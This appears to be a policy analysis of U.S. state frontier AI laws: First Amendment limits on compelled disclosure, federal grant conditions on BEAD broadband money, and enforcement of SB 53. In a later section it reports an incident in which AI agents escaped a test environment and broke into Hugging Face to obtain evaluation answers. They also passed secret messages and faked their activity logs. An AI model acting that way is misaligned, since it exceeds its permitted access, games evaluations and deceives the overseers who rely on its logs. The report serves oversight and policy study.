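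The Task Force does not appear to have started a lawsuit of its own by early December, eleven months after Bondi created it. In November, the Justice Department set up a separate AI task force, whose announced job is to police the misuse of AI, not to challenge state laws. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

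### How courts judge required disclosures

Neither federal filing concerned a frontier AI law. A free speech challenge could apply more directly to those laws, because they work largely by requiring companies to publish information. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, including speech by companies.

How much a state has to prove depends on the kind of statement it requires:

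- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a state dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to much regulation of commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without restricting or compelling more speech than necessary.
- The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), about a lawyer whose advertisement did not mention that clients who lost might owe court costs. A state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

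Most disputes are about which test applies. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded abortions. Its reasons were that the notices concerned someone else's services and a controversial subject. But the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

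The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since ruled both for and against required warnings. In 2019, it let Berkeley require phone shops to warn customers about exposure to radio waves, and accepted that states may require disclosures for reasons other than preventing deception. In 2023, it rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators disagreed that the chemical posed that risk.

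Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are more worrying for SB 53. One concerned a California law that made online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and plan to reduce the risk. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because companies had to form and state opinions about sensitive subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, brought by Musk's social media company, the court reached a similar result about a law requiring platforms to report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation, even though platforms were free to adopt any policy they liked.

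### California's training data law

xAI is now asking the same court to block AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any model they offer to the public in the state, as explained in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). xAI sued Attorney General Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

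xAI says the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) identifies these as claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. In its request for an injunction, the company called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would help competitors copy its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. State Assembly member Jacqui Irwin had argued that consumers could use the disclosed information to compare products.

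On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused an injunction that would have suspended the law while the case continues. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates this decision by calling it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law, since xAI can still win the case. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

Several outside groups filed amicus briefs for California in July. The most notable came from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large developers control what the public can learn about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly on information. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* calls for courts to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

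On this theory, the First Amendment protects commercial speech largely because it informs the public, so a rule that gives the public more accurate information serves the same purpose. Knight's support is especially significant because Knight usually works to limit the government's power over speech. But it asked the court to affirm Bernal's decision only on the First Amendment claim, so a victory there would not settle the trade secrets argument.

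AI safety advocates also filed briefs in the case. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed one with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. It argued in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that a company using AI in hiring, for example, cannot judge its own legal risk if it knows nothing about how the developer trained the model. In another brief, AI researchers and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI warned that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means that a model was trained on the questions later used to test it, which can make it look more capable than it is.

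Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for the company, by then called SpaceXAI, could invalidate existing and future transparency laws beyond the dataset rule these groups were defending.

### What this means for SB 53

How far that danger extends to SB 53 depends on how the Ninth Circuit rules. If it decides that California cannot require even a summary of datasets, SB 53 will be in serious legal jeopardy, because a list of data sources is largely factual, while a safety framework contains judgements about what could go wrong. A victory for California would matter less for SB 53, since the court could approve factual summaries without deciding anything about risk assessments.

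SB 53's disclosure duties are not all equally vulnerable:

| Duty in SB 53 | A developer's likely objection | California's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | The company must decide what counts as an incident | The law defines the term, and the reports are mostly factual |
| Publish a report with each new model | Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Much of the report is basic product information, such as intended uses |
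| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The company must take a public position on a disputed subject | The company describes its own practices and chooses its own thresholds |
| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from models used internally | Nobody is selling these models, so the lenient rules for commercial speech should not apply | The public never sees the summaries, so the company conveys no public message |

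Incident reports look fairly safe from a free speech challenge. They resemble the reports that governments have long required after industrial accidents, and few people would call them statements of opinion. The confidential summaries are more vulnerable than they seem, because in the 2024 case about children's services, the Ninth Circuit did not accept that confidentiality resolved the free speech problem.

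The safety framework is the most important target for a challenge, since much of SB 53 depends on it. A challenger would argue that catastrophic risk from AI is at least as contested as the cancer risk from glyphosate, and could quote the White House's leaked draft of the order, which dismissed SB 53's premise as "purely speculative". California could reply that the law does not require any company to warn that AI is dangerous. A developer can write that it considers a risk remote and explain why.

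*X Corp.* weakens this reply, because the platforms in that case could also state their own views. Subject matter is a better distinction. Those platforms had to explain how they treated other people's lawful political speech, which gave officials a way to press them to remove it. SB 53 requires a developer to describe what it does to stop its product from helping to build a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. That is much closer to ordinary product safety, so a court could reasonably apply a more lenient test.

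SB 53 is in a stronger position on trade secrets than the training data law because it lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The major developers were also publishing safety frameworks before the law required them, so most would struggle to argue that publication destroys their business. Voluntary publication does not defeat the speech claim, though, because people can object to being forced to say what they would have said anyway.

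Nobody appears to have brought a First Amendment case against SB 53. xAI is the company most likely to do so, having sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over AI laws within seven months. The Justice Department could also try, although the 1964 statute would not help it join a case about speech alone. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York, where a 2009 appeals court ruling would be a useful precedent for the RAISE Act. That ruling let New York City require chain restaurants to post calorie counts, but those are measurements, unlike forecasts of catastrophe.

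The sponsors' preference for a light-touch law therefore created a legal risk. Disclosure costs companies little, which makes SB 53 hard to attack as a burden on interstate commerce, but requiring it raises First Amendment questions. A law that required specific tests or security measures would regulate conduct more than speech and might be less vulnerable to xAI's argument. It would also cost developers more, which would strengthen a commerce clause challenge and make the law harder to pass.

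## Whether Washington can withhold grants from states with AI laws

The Justice Department has to persuade a judge to strike down a state AI law, but a federal agency can withhold a grant and leave the state to sue for the money. Bullock thought section 5 of the order, which deals with grants, had the most potential of any provision to affect state AI legislation. Even legislators confident that their bill was constitutional might drop it to protect several hundred million dollars.

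### How $21 billion came to be at risk

Section 5(a) covers BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use for the moratorium. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs it, divided the money among 56 states and territories in June 2023. Many states expected to spend most or all of their share building networks, according to *New BEAD* on the industry blog POTs and PANs.

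In June 2025, NTIA told states to run a new round of bidding that favoured the cheapest projects, whatever technology they used. Building costs fell so far that about $21 billion, half the program, was left over. According to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*, the original rules would have let states spend leftover money on purposes such as job training, telehealth and cybersecurity. West Virginia had planned to spend $90 million on rural cell towers. But NTIA withdrew its approval of all these plans when it changed the bidding rules, so states were already waiting for permission to use the money when Trump tied it to the Commerce list.

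Section 5(b) could affect much more money, though the amount is harder to estimate. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and Bullock estimated that more than a quarter of this comes through discretionary grants, where an agency has some choice about who gets the money. Congress gave some agencies so much choice that they may be able to refuse a grant for almost any reason, and a few programs may have a real connection to AI policy. Bullock still expected most discretionary grants to be unaffected, because Congress never anticipated that agencies would use them to discourage AI laws.

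### What California and Arkansas could lose

California has less money at risk under section 5(a) than early reports implied. LAist's *Why Trump's new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard* reported that $1.8 billion was at stake, but noted that the state had already committed much of it to specific projects. California's full allocation is $1.86 billion, according to Fierce Network (2026). The state has accepted about $1.4 billion of that to connect roughly 270,000 locations. The order's BEAD exclusion doesn't cover construction money, so it could affect only the remaining $460 million or so.

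Arkansas is a useful comparison because it is small and rural, and LAist listed it among the states that enacted the most AI bills in 2025. NTIA allocated it about $1.02 billion in 2023, and POTs and PANs put its leftover money at $692 million.

| | California | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|
| BEAD allocation | $1.86 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Construction | About $1.4 billion | About $330 million |
| Leftover money the order could reach | About $460 million | $692 million |
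| Leftover money as a share of the allocation | 25% | 68% |
| Leftover money per resident | About $12 | About $220 |

The construction figure for Arkansas is the allocation minus the leftover money, so it may include some administrative costs. Even so, Arkansas has more to lose than California in total, and nearly twenty times as much per resident.

Bullock quoted a similar argument that Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry made during the fight over the moratorium. They said small conservative states needed BEAD money, while wealthy progressive states like California and New York could give it up and keep enforcing their technology laws. The threat to withhold grants is therefore weakest against those two states, which have the best-known frontier AI laws.

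Withholding the money also falls heavily on states that voted for Trump in 2024. POTs and PANs listed twelve states with large amounts of leftover money, including $2.04 billion for Texas and $1 billion for Georgia. All twelve voted for him, and they account for about $10.7 billion, roughly half the national total. That may explain why Republicans were among those trying to get the money released. Senators Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia introduced a bill in December 2025 that would require NTIA to pay it to the states, and two Kentucky Republicans introduced a matching bill in the House.

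### The states' case

The states' simplest argument is that Congress has already decided who gets the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025) describes the 2021 statute as directing NTIA to make grants to the 56 states and territories. The statute guarantees each state at least $100 million and divides most of the rest according to how many homes and businesses lack broadband. It contains nothing about AI. Bullock found no sign in the statute that NTIA has unlimited discretion to withhold money for reasons largely unrelated to broadband.

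NTIA's lawyers could reply that the statute requires the agency to check whether a state's plan serves the public interest. But that check concerns how the state would spend the grant, and reading it as permission to judge the state's other laws would stretch its meaning.

The states would also have a constitutional argument. The Spending Clause lets Congress attach conditions to federal money, and the Supreme Court has allowed a wide range of them. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But the Court also said that a condition must be unambiguous, related to the purpose of the spending, and not so coercive that a state has no real choice.

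**Relation to the program.** In *Dole*, the link was safe travel, because young people drove across state borders to drink and some crashed on the way home. Trump's order bases its link on the claim that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, because a transparency rule for AI companies would hardly affect anyone's ability to lay cable. POTs and PANs, citing an article in the legal publication Lawfare, pointed out another weakness. If a law is related to broadband because it might reduce demand for an online product, NTIA could withhold money over a state's rules for any web application that uses a lot of bandwidth.

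The Supreme Court compared federal grants to contracts in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), and said a state can accept a condition only if it knows what the condition is. It also warned against surprising states with new conditions after they have joined a program. States began planning their BEAD projects years before Trump mentioned AI laws, and he did not define "onerous". Commerce could fix the vagueness by publishing a precise list, but the condition would still have come after states had joined the program.

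The coercion argument seems to be the weakest of the three. The Court has found a spending condition coercive only once, in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for low-income people, risked losing all their existing Medicaid funding, which was more than 10% of an average state's budget. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1%. California's $460 million is about 0.15% of a state budget of more than $300 billion. Arkansas spends more than $30 billion a year, including federal money, so its $692 million would be around 2% of one year's spending, and it could lose the money only once.

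Bullock thought withholding the money was "arguably" coercive, and that view has some merit. In *NFIB*, Chief Justice Roberts was also troubled that Congress was using money from one program to force states into what he considered a different one. The order would use broadband grants to change AI laws, and those are less closely related than two versions of Medicaid. But a judge who wanted to rule for the states could more easily do so on the grounds of relatedness or clarity.

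In all three cases, Congress had written the terms. NTIA would be adding a condition that Congress declined to write when the Senate struck the moratorium. The appeals court that ruled against Trump's 2017 order on sanctuary jurisdictions reasoned that Congress controls federal spending and a president cannot attach his own conditions without its permission.

### Why a judge might not decide the question

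The BEAD statute makes NTIA's decisions unusually hard to challenge in court, mainly because of two subsections, so even a strong legal argument may never be considered.

Subsection (o) of 47 U.S.C. § 1702 exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision if the agency ignored important evidence or explained the decision poorly. NTIA's explanation of how AI laws harm broadband would be vulnerable to such a challenge, so the exemption takes away one of the states' better arguments.

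Under subsection (n), challenges go to the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must uphold NTIA's decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. Courts use a similar standard for private arbitration awards, which they usually uphold even if the arbitrator got the law wrong. If this standard applies, NTIA could win in court despite misreading the statute in good faith.

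States would try to avoid subsection (n) in two ways. First, they could argue that the statute gave NTIA no power to impose the condition, so its decision was not really made "under" the statute. Bullock noted that courts sometimes accept this reasoning but treat it as a narrow exception. It has since become harder to rely on, because the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such a claim needs more than an ordinary legal error and generally requires an agency to have defied a specific prohibition in a statute. The BEAD statute sets out how NTIA is to allocate the money, but it does not specifically forbid conditions about AI.

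The second way is to rely on the Constitution. Courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred them from hearing constitutional claims, so an argument under the Spending Clause has a better chance of being heard. The government would probably answer that the states are really complaining that NTIA exceeded its powers under the statute, which does not by itself violate the Constitution. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a dispute about closing a naval shipyard. The states should therefore stress the clarity and relatedness requirements, which bind Congress too, and not just the lack of authorisation.

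It is also somewhat unclear which court could order payment. In two emergency rulings in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that grantees seeking to recover cancelled federal grants should generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly hears claims for money. But in the second case it left a district court free to review the guidance behind the cancellations. States therefore have a reason to challenge a BEAD notice as soon as it appears, before NTIA has denied anyone funding.

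Agencies must send new rules to Congress before the rules take effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that NTIA had not done this with its 2025 changes to BEAD. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025) warned investors that this lapse and the AI order together increased the risk of disruption to BEAD funding. The lapse probably won't help the states much in court, since judges generally cannot review this kind of failure.

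Bullock's uncertainty about whether the administration could legally withhold BEAD money still looks justified, though the main doubt is whether states can get a court to hear their challenge. If a judge ruled on the merits, the states would probably win.

### The ruling on transport grants

The closest precedent concerns immigration. After Trump ordered agencies to keep federal money from sanctuary jurisdictions, the Department of Transportation added a condition to all its grant agreements requiring recipients to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. A group of states sued in federal district court in Rhode Island and obtained a preliminary injunction. In early November 2025, about five weeks before Trump signed the AI order, the court ruled the condition unlawful on three grounds.

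| Ground in the Rhode Island ruling | Would it work for BEAD money? | Would it work for other discretionary grants? |
|---|---|---|
| The department exceeded its powers under the grant statutes | A strong argument, but subsection (n) may stop a judge from considering it | Depends on how much freedom Congress gave the agency |
| The condition was arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act | Probably not, because of subsection (o) | Usually yes |
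| The condition violated the Spending Clause | Probably, if the judge treats it as a true constitutional claim | Yes, if the grant has little to do with AI |

The ruling helps states more under section 5(b) than under section 5(a), because the two subsections protect only BEAD decisions. An agency that conditioned an ordinary road or policing grant on a state's AI laws would face all three arguments.

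Bullock cautioned in December 2025 that an appeals court or the Supreme Court might still reverse the decision. Until a higher court adopts its reasoning, judges elsewhere can disagree with it. Appeals courts had already split over similar grant conditions during Trump's first term. In 2020, the appeals court that covers New York ruled that the Justice Department could require states that took certain policing grants to cooperate on immigration. It read the statute as giving the department that power. Several other appeals courts ruled against the department.

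States would have less procedural help in a BEAD case than they had in Rhode Island. Bullock wrote that a cynical observer might expect states to do better on appeal in a case about AI, because AI divides the parties less than immigration does. But that political advantage would probably not make up for the reduced procedural help.

### What became of the list and the notice

Neither the Commerce list nor the BEAD notice, both due on 11 March 2026, appears to have come out by early December.

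Commerce seems not to have published its evaluation of state laws. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the department had published it on the deadline, but five days later Axios listed it among the tasks that officials had not completed or publicly announced. Commerce did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Without the evaluation, the public does not know which laws the department considers onerous, and the FCC's 90-day period has not begun.

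NTIA has repeatedly postponed the BEAD notice. It announced the first delay on 6 March, saying that it needed more time to review comments and consult state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On 22 April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that he hoped to finish within two months. On 30 June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance would arrive "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

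In April, Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers (2026), asked NTIA to release his state's remaining money, more than $300 million. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026), members of Congress called the delay in releasing states' money unlawful. They argued that the statute requires NTIA to approve one final plan from each state, covering both construction and other uses, and that NTIA had approved only half of each plan.

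NTIA finished approving the construction plans on 25 August. Soon afterwards, Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) said it was still unclear how Commerce would enforce the AI condition. On 3 September, NTIA finally issued a notice that opened a new bidding round for homes and businesses the first had missed, and left other uses of the money for later guidance. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) pointed out that this guidance would also have to specify which states were ineligible because of their AI laws. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that six senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance on 30 September.

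The new bidding round could reduce the amount the administration can withhold. The Advanced Communications Law & Policy Institute at New York Law School estimated that the round might use $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, StateScoop reported. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for other purposes. POTs and PANs expected the round to use only a small fraction of the money and suspected that NTIA had designed it to delay a decision about the rest.

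No state appears to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law. But as of September, no state had received the leftover money from NTIA either, whether or not it had an AI law. This delay has weakened the threat, because repealing an AI law would not have gotten a state its share any sooner. ABC News reported in June that legislators in many states were still passing AI laws.

The record doesn't establish that the administration was bluffing. NTIA had other reasons to delay, including wanting to finish the construction plans first and disagreements about what the money was for. Lutnick had described the leftover billions as savings for taxpayers but later assured senators that states would get to use them. The AI condition remains in the order, and Commerce could publish its list at any time.

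### California takes the money and disputes the terms

A separate BEAD condition, on net neutrality, has already tested how a state might respond. Net neutrality laws require internet providers to treat all websites and apps equally, and California's is the strongest in the country. Under terms the Trump administration updated in 2025, a state that accepts BEAD money must stop enforcing these laws and any that affect broadband prices. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* explains that the state's promise not to enforce them protects each participating provider everywhere it operates in the state, not only on the lines it builds with federal money.

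Advocacy groups urged California to refuse the grant. One group, Public Knowledge, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040, more than ten times the grant's value. The state accepted anyway, Johnson (2026) reported on 3 November in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. But the California Public Utilities Commission sent Commerce a letter saying that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

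California's complaint about vagueness is essentially the argument from *Pennhurst*. If NTIA later accuses the state of breaking the agreement, a court may have to decide whether California knowingly accepted the condition. The letter is evidence that California and NTIA had not agreed on what the condition meant. NTIA could answer that California understood the terms well enough to object to them.

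California could try the same approach if NTIA offered it the remaining $460 million in return for a promise about SB 53. Its case would be stronger than one against the net neutrality terms, because net neutrality concerns broadband and SB 53 does not. But under Section 5(a), a state on the Commerce list would be ineligible and would have to sue before it received any money, whereas the net neutrality terms let a state take the money and dispute them afterwards.

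## Defending enacted laws while passing new ones

By early December 2026, a year after Trump signed the order, no court or federal agency had displaced a frontier AI law. There appear to have been no lawsuits over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no serious attempts to repeal either. The groups behind these laws had promised to protect them, but the laws faced few challenges in the courts or state legislatures. The groups instead spent much of the year trying to extend the laws, and the biggest result was a stricter law in Illinois.

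Protecting a law can mean at least four kinds of work:

- opposing legislators who want to repeal or weaken it;
- pressing officials to enforce it;
- helping the state's lawyers when someone challenges it in court;
- keeping its terms narrow enough to survive such a challenge.

These aims can conflict. A narrow law is easier to defend but may give officials little to enforce. That problem became obvious in California in the summer, when OpenAI's models hacked another company and a state official said SB 53 did not require a report.

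### What an outside group can do in court

The easiest way for a group to take part in a lawsuit is to file an amicus brief. The brief can give judges evidence or a legal theory that the state's lawyers left out, but the group cannot call witnesses, block a settlement or appeal. In July 2026, several organisations filed briefs supporting California in xAI's appeal over the state's training data law. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined a data integrity coalition's brief, which argued that basic disclosures can help reveal copyright problems, bias and market concentration. The Knight Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed others. All of these groups were also indirectly defending SB 53, because a broad ruling for xAI would threaten it.

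A group can instead ask to intervene as a party, with its own evidence and arguments. A federal court must admit a group that applies promptly, has an interest the case could damage, and cannot rely on an existing party to protect that interest. The Ninth Circuit has accepted that an advocacy group has such an interest in a measure it supported. The usual obstacle is that judges presume a state will defend its own law adequately. In *Prete v. Bradbury* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a trial judge was wrong to let backers of an Oregon ballot measure intervene as of right, because Oregon's lawyers were already defending it.

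Intervention by outside groups matters most when the state's lawyer declines to defend a law, but that is also when those groups have the least power. In 2010, a federal judge struck down Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, and the governor and attorney general chose not to appeal. The ballot measure's sponsors appealed instead. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the Supreme Court held that they had no standing to appeal because the ruling had not injured them personally. The organisations that sponsored SB 53 would be in an even weaker position, because state law gave the Proposition 8 sponsors an official role in the ballot process, while the sponsor of an ordinary bill only helps write it and campaigns for it.

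A state can authorise people other than its attorney general to defend its laws. In *Berger v. North Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2022), the Supreme Court let North Carolina's legislative leaders join a case in which the attorney general was already defending the state, because state law gave them that right.

A state law is most at risk when the state's attorney general agrees with the federal government's challenge to it. In June 2025, the Justice Department sued Texas over a law that let some undocumented students pay in-state tuition. Texas agreed that the law was invalid, and a judge struck it down the same day, before any outside group could intervene. A frontier AI law in a Republican-led state could be struck down the same way. The risk is remote for existing frontier AI laws, because California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic attorneys general.

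### SB 53 in its first year

Outside groups have even fewer ways to get the state to enforce SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, so a group that suspects a violation can do little more than complain to him and the press.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own safety plan and be honest about it. Attorney General Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but Bonta does not appear to have brought a case over the complaint. The dispute was partly about what OpenAI's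 framework meant, and similar disputes are likely because each developer writes its own rules and can leave them vague.

A more serious test came in July. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Agents running on these models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the hacking evaluation. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

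OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but less certain conclusion for LawAI. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth does not, but it applies only if all of these conditions are met:

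1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the hack arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and did not expect an attack on a real company. They were less sure about the first, since nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The third looked hardest to satisfy because the attack had injured nobody and cost little.

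Later evidence makes the first condition easier to meet. The research organisation METR reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Snow had testified more than two weeks earlier, and his answer now looks weaker. The third condition is still debatable. A cautious official could treat a coordinated attack that nobody ordered as a sign of greater catastrophic risk, but the act does not explain how to judge this.

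Even a mandatory report might have given the state very little information, because SB 53 requires little more than the date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer doesn't have to report anything until it has established deception or increased risk, even though officials need the report to find out whether either occurred.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders will struggle to check compliance themselves. Large developers submit their assessments of risk from internal use to the state in confidence, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must also report to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it learns about, but the reports leave out trade secrets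 and sensitive security information.

### Calls to strengthen it

Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, responded to the hack by asking for more than the act provides. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. He praised METR's investigation but noted that it barely covered OpenAI's failures as an organisation. OpenAI had given the investigators access on the condition that they not examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had handled the incident.

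Wiener, the author of both bills, said SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That is plausible, because the earlier bill required a report when a model acted on its own without a user's request, or when a developer's controls failed critically, even if there was no deception or injury. But the event still had to increase the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53. Wiener was also running for Congress at the time, which gave him an interest in saying that events had proved him right.

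LawAI's proposals went beyond restoring the older bill. Arnold and Llerena wanted developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody had been hurt, and to tell the government more about models they use only internally. They also wanted regulators to have the power to investigate, and to adjust the reporting rules without a new statute. To limit the burden, they suggested regular summaries for most incidents and urgent reports only for the worst.

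OpenAI joined the calls for a stronger law, though it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company used a post on 21 August to ask the state to require stronger security and the monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, though he accepted that the rules might also be necessary. His concern applies only if legislators extend SB 53's heavier duties to smaller firms. California's legislative session ended ten days after the post, which left little time to act on it that year.

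Requiring broader incident reports would add little legal risk to SB 53, but requiring monitoring would cost developers much more, which would give them a stronger argument under the commerce clause. In Fortune, OpenAI described "great cost and delays" from its new safeguards.

One provision makes the act easier to defend. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the emergency office can designate federal reporting rules that are at least roughly equivalent to California's, and developers can then follow those instead. If the federal government adopted such a rule, developers would not have to satisfy two systems.

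### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into the hack and sued OpenAI on 16 November in a state court in San Francisco. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He did not base the case on SB 53 and did not need a breach of it to sue, but a breach could help support the unfair competition claim because that law covers business practices that break almost any other law.

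He alleged that OpenAI had told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while ignoring signs that agents were escaping. He said the company had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. He asked for a court order changing how OpenAI does business and wanted the company to give up any profits from the practices he called risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

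One of Bonta's allegations, that OpenAI had failed to comply with its own internal policies, resembles a violation of SB 53, which penalises large developers that do not follow their published frameworks. But the act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI, while a judge in a public nuisance case can order the company to change how it tests its models.

The lawsuit therefore shows that California can act against a frontier developer without its frontier AI law. A coalition of attorneys general that included Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday, a Republican, cited similar general laws on consumer protection and data privacy in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such laws are harder for the Task Force to challenge as AI regulation because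 they apply to every business.

They are a poor substitute for SB 53 in one respect. Bonta had to rely on subpoenas after the harm was done, and he says OpenAI resisted them. With a wider reporting duty, officials could have learned about some of the earlier escapes before the agents reached Hugging Face.

### New York's late changes to the RAISE Act

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, once the legislature's leaders had agreed to amend the act in the new year. New York governors often sign bills after reaching such agreements.

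Her changes brought the bill much closer to SB 53. They replaced the training-cost threshold with one based on revenue and removed the ban on releasing a model that failed the developer's own tests. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. But unlike California, it has no whistleblower provisions, and neither state requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

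The dates suggest, but don't prove, that the order weakened the bill. Trump had complained about a patchwork of state rules, and matching California was a sensible response. The draft order had been public since November, so Hochul had time to take it into account.

The changes suggest that Trump's order was not Hochul's main reason for softening the bill. The order told the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel companies to disclose information, and Hochul kept the disclosure duties. She dropped the restriction on releasing models, which the order did not mention. If she had mainly feared federal retaliation, she could have vetoed the bill. She had other reasons to soften it. Technology companies had opposed it since before it passed in June, and in September Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law she could copy. The order may have given her more leverage in the negotiations, but the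 outcome can be explained without it.

### Illinois adds independent audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, nearly seven months after the order. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act's basic duties follow those in California's and New York's laws. Covered developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027.

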